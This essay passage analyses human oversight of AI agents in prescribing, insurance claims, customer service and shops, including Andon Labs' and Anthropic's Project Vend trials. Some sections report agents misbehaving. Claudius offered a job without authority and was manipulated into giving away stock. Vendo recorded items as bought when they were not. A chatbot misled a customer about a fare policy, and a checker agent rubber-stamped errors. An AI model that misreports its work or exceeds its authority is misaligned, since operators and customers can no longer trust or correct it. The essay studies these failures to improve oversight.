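In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew that class by itself, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Reviewers then check about 10% of renewals at random. Starting again with each class is sensible, because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. Since reviewers check a percentage, the number of checks grows with the service. This makes the estimate of the AI's accuracy more precise, but the company has to keep hiring reviewers, whereas a fixed weekly sample keeps the workload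 constant.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lasts 12 months and states that easing the rules for the company does not endorse its AI. Utah added the acne pilot in October, along with pilots for refills and pelvic-floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Critics think the state is moving too fast or in the wrong way. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls its approach a flawed playbook for regulators. The pilots' results could help settle the argument if the companies publish how many prescriptions physicians reviewed, how many they changed and what happened to the patients.

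### Matching review to the stakes and testing the reviewers

A firm can get more from the same review hours by first checking the decisions where errors cost the most than by checking a random sample. Suppose 300 of the insurer's 6,000 daily decisions are refusals or large payments, where an error costs an average of $2,000, and an error in the other 5,700 costs $50. The agent gets 2% of each kind wrong, and two adjusters have time for 600 reviews.

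| How the adjusters use 600 reviews | Expected loss avoided per day |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all decisions | $1,416 |
| All 300 costly decisions and a random 300 of the rest | $9,840 |

Checking the costly decisions first avoids almost seven times as much loss in the same 15 hours. The 300 random checks account for only $240 of the loss avoided, but the insurer should keep them. Without them, it would never find out that the agent had begun to make a new kind of mistake in small claims, or that some mistakes in those claims cost far more than $50.

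Neither method shows how many errors the adjusters overlook. The insurer can estimate this by adding known errors to the claims the adjusters review. If it plants 50 and they catch 40, they catch about 80%, with a margin of roughly 11 points either way. If they also found 96 real errors in the same period, the agent probably made about 120, and about 24 got through.

If the planted errors are more obvious than the agent's own, the estimate will overstate how well the adjusters catch the agent's errors. Planting many errors can also make adjusters more alert, which is good for customers but inflates the measured catch rate.

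Some engineers proposed a related idea, making the machine fail more often so that operators would stay alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it. The insurer can avoid much of this problem by telling adjusters that some errors are tests, revealing each test after the review, and leaving the tests out of the agent's record. If an adjuster misses a planted error, the insurer also has to catch it before a customer gets the wrong letter.

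### Responsibility without control

Firms often put a person in charge of an AI system so that someone will answer for its mistakes. If that person lacks the time or information to prevent the mistakes, the arrangement protects the firm but not the customer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the companies behind it.

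One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation they had rarely practised, and they stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone hides the role of the automation and of the people who designed the work around it.

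An office worker can end up in the same position in less dramatic circumstances. In the arrangement where two adjusters spend nine seconds on each decision, each approves 3,000 a day, and about 48 of those are wrong. The insurer's records would show a human approval for every one. A fairer rule would hold adjusters responsible for what they could have noticed in the time they had, and hold the manager who set the quota responsible for the rest.

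Legal responsibility for an AI system's decisions is unsettled. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for the consequences. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health-law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Insurance can compensate a patient, but it leaves open whether a physician who reviewed one prescription in ten is responsible for the rest.

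The European Union's AI Act tries to give overseers real control, at least over systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Companies must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the people who oversee it must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
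- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this rule in policing, migration and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. According to an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use before these dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

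Article 14 addresses several of these problems, since an adjuster who knows the agent's weaknesses and can override it has more control. But it sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily address such a requirement. A company can prove that it has a stop button or has held a course on automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that people can still follow bad advice after taking such a course. Planting errors would be a more direct test, because it would show whether overseers correct the system.

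### How future reviewers learn the work

Today's adjusters can judge an agent's decisions because they spent years settling claims. Bainbridge saw the same thing in plants in 1983, where the people monitoring the machines had once run the process by hand. She worried that later generations would lack those skills. If agents take over the simple claims that beginners used to learn on, the insurer may eventually have no one who can tell when the agent is wrong.

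In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman compares two jobs he held at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He was a junior economist there in the 1990s and chaired the council from 2013 to the start of 2017. The junior job consisted mainly of short analyses, memos on economic data, and drafts of reports and speeches. Furman believes AI could now do 95% of it under the direction of senior people. He does not think AI could do the chair's job, which was mostly meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

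The council had about 35 people, and Furman thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of its work. This is one person's judgement, and many of Furman's former colleagues reacted badly to it. If it is roughly right, the council could do that work with few junior posts. But Furman, who later became chair, learned by doing the work that AI can do most easily, and writes that this early job and the mentoring that came with it were essential to what followed.

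One reply is that people can learn in other ways. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and a trainee adjuster could settle a thousand past claims and compare each answer with the correct one, which would take years with live cases. AI may even improve training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study looked back at only six endoscopists, so it shows at most that training with AI need not do harm. The less experienced doctors in Norway also found more polyps with AI and showed no clear loss without it.

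Bainbridge's paper supports part of this reply. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant. But classroom teaching without practice doesn't last, and nobody can simulate a fault that no one has thought of. Past claims have the same limit, since they contain the mistakes the insurer already knows about. A trainee economist could practise on old data, but would not learn how a president's staff react when a forecast is wrong. Trainees therefore still need some live work alongside experienced people.

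It is harder to say who will pay for the training. In an invented example, a junior adjuster costs an insurer $60,000 a year and does work worth $50,000, so the training costs $10,000 a year. If an agent can do the same work for $5,000, the junior's work is worth only $5,000, and the cost of training rises to $55,000. Once trained, the adjuster may also leave for a competitor. Each firm then has a reason to let others do the training. The council is an extreme case, because most of its staff stay only temporarily, and many are on leave from universities or heading for a doctorate. If it stopped training economists, most of the loss would fall on other employers.

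The damage would also take a long time to appear. Suppose an industry has 100 qualified reviewers, five leave each year, and training takes eight years. If it stops taking trainees today, people already in training replace those who leave for the next eight years, so the number stays at 100. If the industry notices the shortage only then and starts training again, the first new reviewers arrive eight years later, when 60 are left. The fall in hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations would be an early sign of such a shortage, if it lasts and if AI is the cause.

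By then, agents may be so reliable that 60 reviewers are more than enough, but nobody can be sure of that, so training is partly a precaution. A firm could keep hiring trainees in smaller numbers, have them settle some claims before seeing the agent's answer, and pay experienced adjusters to go through the differences with them. The firm could also use those claims to measure how often the agent and the trainees are wrong.

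## How deployments fail when part of a job is overlooked

A firm that gives part of a job to an AI agent usually plans from a job description or a count of finished cases, and both leave things out. If the wholesaler's agent took over most of the clerk's paperwork, the plan could fail in four ways:

- A task that nobody listed stops. While sending out bills, the clerk used to notice when a regular customer was ordering less, and told the owner.
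- A task loses the context it needed. The agent rejects an invoice because it doesn't know that the owner agreed to a higher price by phone.
- Nobody answers for the result. The agent pays a supplier the wrong amount, and neither the clerk nor the software company thinks it is their job to put it right.
- The remaining staff can't keep up with the exceptions. The agent passes on 30 disputed invoices a week to a clerk who has time for 20.

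One deployment can fail in several of these ways at once, and companies seldom publish enough to tell them apart.

### What Klarna's count of chats left out

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI customer-service assistant in early 2024. In its first month, the assistant handled two-thirds of customer chats, or 2.3 million, according to CX Dive. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 the company had stopped hiring and its headcount had fallen by 22% to 3,500, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wanted to cut headcount to 2,000, according to Finextra.

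If 700 people had shared those 2.3 million chats, each would have handled about 150 per working day, or one every three minutes. Many of the chats must have been quick questions, unless agents dealt with several customers at once. The total counts a quick question the same as a long dispute.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again (Fortune, 2025). The company began a pilot in which students, professionals and entrepreneurs answer customers from home. A spokesperson told CX Dive that the AI solves the easy problems and people handle "the moments that matter". The new role also includes giving Klarna feedback on its products. This may be an unlisted task, since people who talk to annoyed customers all day learn what is wrong with a product, and a count of finished chats does not include what they pass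 on. But Klarna's statements do not establish that this feedback was what it had lost. Lower quality could also mean wrong answers, or customers who wanted to talk to a person.

Klarna kept using AI after its reversal, though headlines gave the impression that it had given up. Siemiatkowski said later in 2025 that the change did not mean rehiring people en masse, according to ITPro. The pilot was meant partly to replace some of the thousands of workers Klarna employs through outsourcing firms, so many of the new recruits would take work from other people rather than from the assistant. The assistant's share of the work kept growing even as Klarna added people, and by early 2026 Klarna said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

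Before it automates, a firm can look for unlisted tasks by asking staff to note, for a few weeks, everything a call leads them to do besides answering it. After automating, it can keep sending a random 5% of ordinary cases to people. Staff would then still hear from ordinary customers, and the firm could compare how often customers handled by people and those handled by the AI had to contact it again.

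### Commonwealth Bank's 45 withdrawn job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer the phone. The bot handled simple queries, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, a figure the union disputed.

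The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that members described rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders answering phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which cites the Australian Financial Review.

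The bank did not say that the voice bot had failed. The bot could have taken 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, leaving staff with an extra 1,000. But 2,000 calls a week also looks like too few to justify cutting 45 jobs. If each worker spends 30 hours a week on calls, 45 workers provide 1,350 hours, enough to spend about 40 minutes on each of those calls. At 10 minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about 11 people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, such as expecting the bot to take more calls later.

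The margin for error was also small, because the 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff. If staffing has to grow in line with calls, a 2% rise in calls would cancel the whole saving. Before cutting jobs, a firm in this position should wait until staff have met their targets without overtime for several months, including a busy period. It could then reduce the team by not replacing people who leave.

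The bank has since split every role into tasks and skills and committed roughly A$90 million over three years to its workforce programme, according to *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (Neely, 2026). More than 34,000 employees use a career platform that is meant to show them which other roles they could move into. Neely, a business adviser, considers mapping tasks far better than asking which whole roles AI will replace. But a list of tasks would not by itself have prevented the bank's mistake in 2025, when it misjudged how much work remained. The bank would also need to know how many hours each task takes and how that changes from week to week.

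Commonwealth Bank has kept cutting jobs. The union counted more than 1,000 cuts in 2026 by September, including 172 in one technology team, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said that more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. It is unclear how many of the cuts are due to AI. The union also accused the bank of readvertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. In November a parliamentary committee called in the heads of Australia's four largest banks for two days of hearings, and AI and offshoring were expected to take up much of the time, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

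### Eggs for a café without a stove

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in 2026 with an agent called Mona in charge. In its first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

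A cook who does the ordering knows what the kitchen can do with the food, but Mona was given the ordering without the kitchen work. Giving the agent the menu and a list of the equipment would help, but nobody can write down everything a cook knows. The café could also have a barista approve the first order of any new ingredient, which would take a minute and would have stopped both mistakes.

An agent can also lose context that it created itself. Luna, another Andon Labs agent, runs a shop in San Francisco and wrote an attendance policy for its staff. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but never applied the policy. It had lost track of it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it, in August 2026, to search its memory for its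 own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Seeing someone arrive late reminds a human manager of the rule, but Luna had to look it up. A simple program could have counted late arrivals and shown Luna the policy after the third. The delay did little harm here, because Andon Labs formally employs the workers and no one can lose a job on Luna's judgement alone. A similar delay in applying a food-safety rule could have been serious.

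Neither business is doing well. The San Francisco shop had not made a profit by August, and *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a September SFGate article describing a shop with no customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days and that running the AI model often costs at least as much as the day's revenue. These losses are weak evidence about AI managers, because many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs did not open a comparable shop run by a person. Luna also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic already had more capable models.

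### Project Vend and the weakest task

In an earlier, simpler trial, Andon Labs and Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

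Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius did some of these tasks well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service when an employee suggested one, and refused requests for harmful goods. But the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold for $15 online, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days.

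Suppose the shop buys an item for $10 and prices it at $13. With a 25% discount, the customer pays $9.75 and the shop loses 25 cents. If the agent gets better at finding things people want and sells 100 items instead of 10, the loss grows from $2.50 to $25. As in O-ring production, one badly done task reduces the value of the others, but here doing the other tasks well also increases the loss.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and changed how the shop worked. The table is based on Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025).

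| Weak task | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Claudius could always see what it had paid, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer | Weeks with losses became rare |
| Collecting payment | Claudius could create payment links and collect money before ordering | Less risk that customers would not pay |
| Refusing discounts | Better instructions, and a second agent as "CEO" to approve financial decisions | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but more refunds and store credit |
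| Making custom goods | A separate agent with its own design tools | Many of the products made a profit |

Anthropic thinks requiring Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. The CEO agent was much less useful. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A firm that adds a second agent as a checker should therefore test whether it catches the first agent's mistakes.

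Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, since Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Claudius was still easy to mislead. Claudius and the CEO agent were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters who tried the system persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

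Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Petersson was saying people could not do much better than the agent at running a vending machine. Petersson has an interest in saying so, but a test with about 25 Fortune journalists gave the claim some support. The journalists asked Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for a conference. They also tried to trick it, including with a forged letter on hotel notepaper, and it refused. But when dozens of requests came in together, it lost track of several orders. It recorded items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the event. In that test, the agent was weak at keeping track of parallel orders and no longer at refusing improper requests.

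A firm should therefore retest an agent on its tasks after each upgrade, on a busy day and with people trying to cheat it. To prevent the most damaging mistakes, the firm should also set limits in ordinary software that the agent can't override. If the checkout had rejected any price below cost, Claudius could not have sold the cubes at a loss, even to a persuasive customer.

### Who answered for Air Canada's chatbot

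In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

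Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

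This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the case concerned a 2022 chatbot about which Air Canada gave no technical details. A company would still find it hard to argue that the reasoning doesn't apply to a newer agent, because the reasoning depends on who publishes the information, not on how the software works.

In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But the airline offered a C$200 coupon instead of refunding the difference, and the dispute lasted another year. To prevent such disputes, a firm needs someone for each kind of answer who knows the policy, can correct the agent and has the authority to compensate customers the agent has misled.

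A person can also approve the work without checking the part that matters. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to an Associated Press report that October, the first version cited research that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte delivered the report and the government department published it before Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

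Neither organisation has shown how its reviewers worked, so automation bias is only one possible explanation. An invented reference looks like a real one, and someone who reads only for argument and style will miss it. The remedy is to define the human check as an action, such as opening every source and finding the cited passage. Checking 140 references at three minutes each takes seven hours. The person who does this should sign for the references separately, because a signature on the whole report doesn't show who checked what.

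### How often firms reverse a deployment

These cases show how deployments fail but not how often. Suppose 1,000 firms give customer-service work to AI and 50 later reverse the decision. If journalists report 25 of the reversals and 10 of the 950 deployments that last, 71% of the stories are about reversals, although only 5% of the firms reversed. Coverage of a single firm can be skewed in the same way. Commonwealth Bank is well known for withdrawing 45 job cuts, but by the union's count it has cut over 1,000 jobs since, whatever the reasons.

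Some reversals also go unnoticed. A firm that shrank by not replacing people who left, as Klarna mostly did, can start hiring again without announcing it. Other firms may keep a disappointing system and leave customers with worse service. News coverage could therefore make reversals look more or less common than they are.

Surveys do not show how often firms reverse AI deployments. Fortune's 2025 article cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the return it had promised, and even fewer were scaled up. But a project can fall short of an ambitious promise and still be worth keeping, and the figures do not show how many projects replaced any staff. The survey is also more than a year old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. To estimate the rate of reversal, researchers would have to list deployments when they begin, follow all of them for a year or two,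 and record which firms gave the work back to people and why.

### A test before deployment

A firm can find most of these problems before it changes anyone's job. The wholesaler could do the following:

1. List the tasks from observed work. Someone sits with the clerk for a full month, including the month-end, and writes down everything the clerk does. They also ask the people who receive the clerk's work what they would miss.
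2. Run the agent beside the clerk. Both work on the same cases, but the agent can't send or pay anything. Petersson recommends a version of this to large companies, letting an AI run a shadow copy of the firm to see where it fails.
3. Record every exception, how many minutes it took to resolve and what information the agent lacked.
4. Name the person who answers for each result, and check that they have the time and authority to correct it.
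5. Keep a way back, and decide in advance what would make the firm use it.

The trial has to be long enough to reveal rare mistakes, because a few hundred correct cases can't rule them out, as with Utah's acne prescriptions. The wholesaler also can't learn how suppliers and customers will respond to the agent by running it in the background, so it should then let the agent handle a few low-risk cases for real.

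The number of exceptions determines whether the clerk will have enough time. Suppose the clerk spends 50 hours a month processing 500 invoices without the agent. With the agent, the clerk spends 10 hours checking its work and 12 minutes on each exception. If there are more than 200 exceptions a month, the clerk spends more time on invoices than before.

| | Exceptions | Clerk's hours | Hours saved |
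|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Bad month | 200 | 50 | 0 |

If the wholesaler gives the clerk 20 hours of other work based on a normal month, it needs a plan for a bad month, such as choosing work that can wait.

Reversing a deployment is easiest while the people who did the work are still there. Commonwealth Bank could offer its 45 workers their own jobs back because it reversed its decision within weeks, whereas Klarna had to recruit. The wholesaler could keep the clerk's access to the accounts in place for a year and have the clerk process one day's invoices by hand each month. It might decide to return the matching to the clerk if exceptions take more than 40 hours in each of two consecutive months, or if the agent makes a payment that the firm can't recover.
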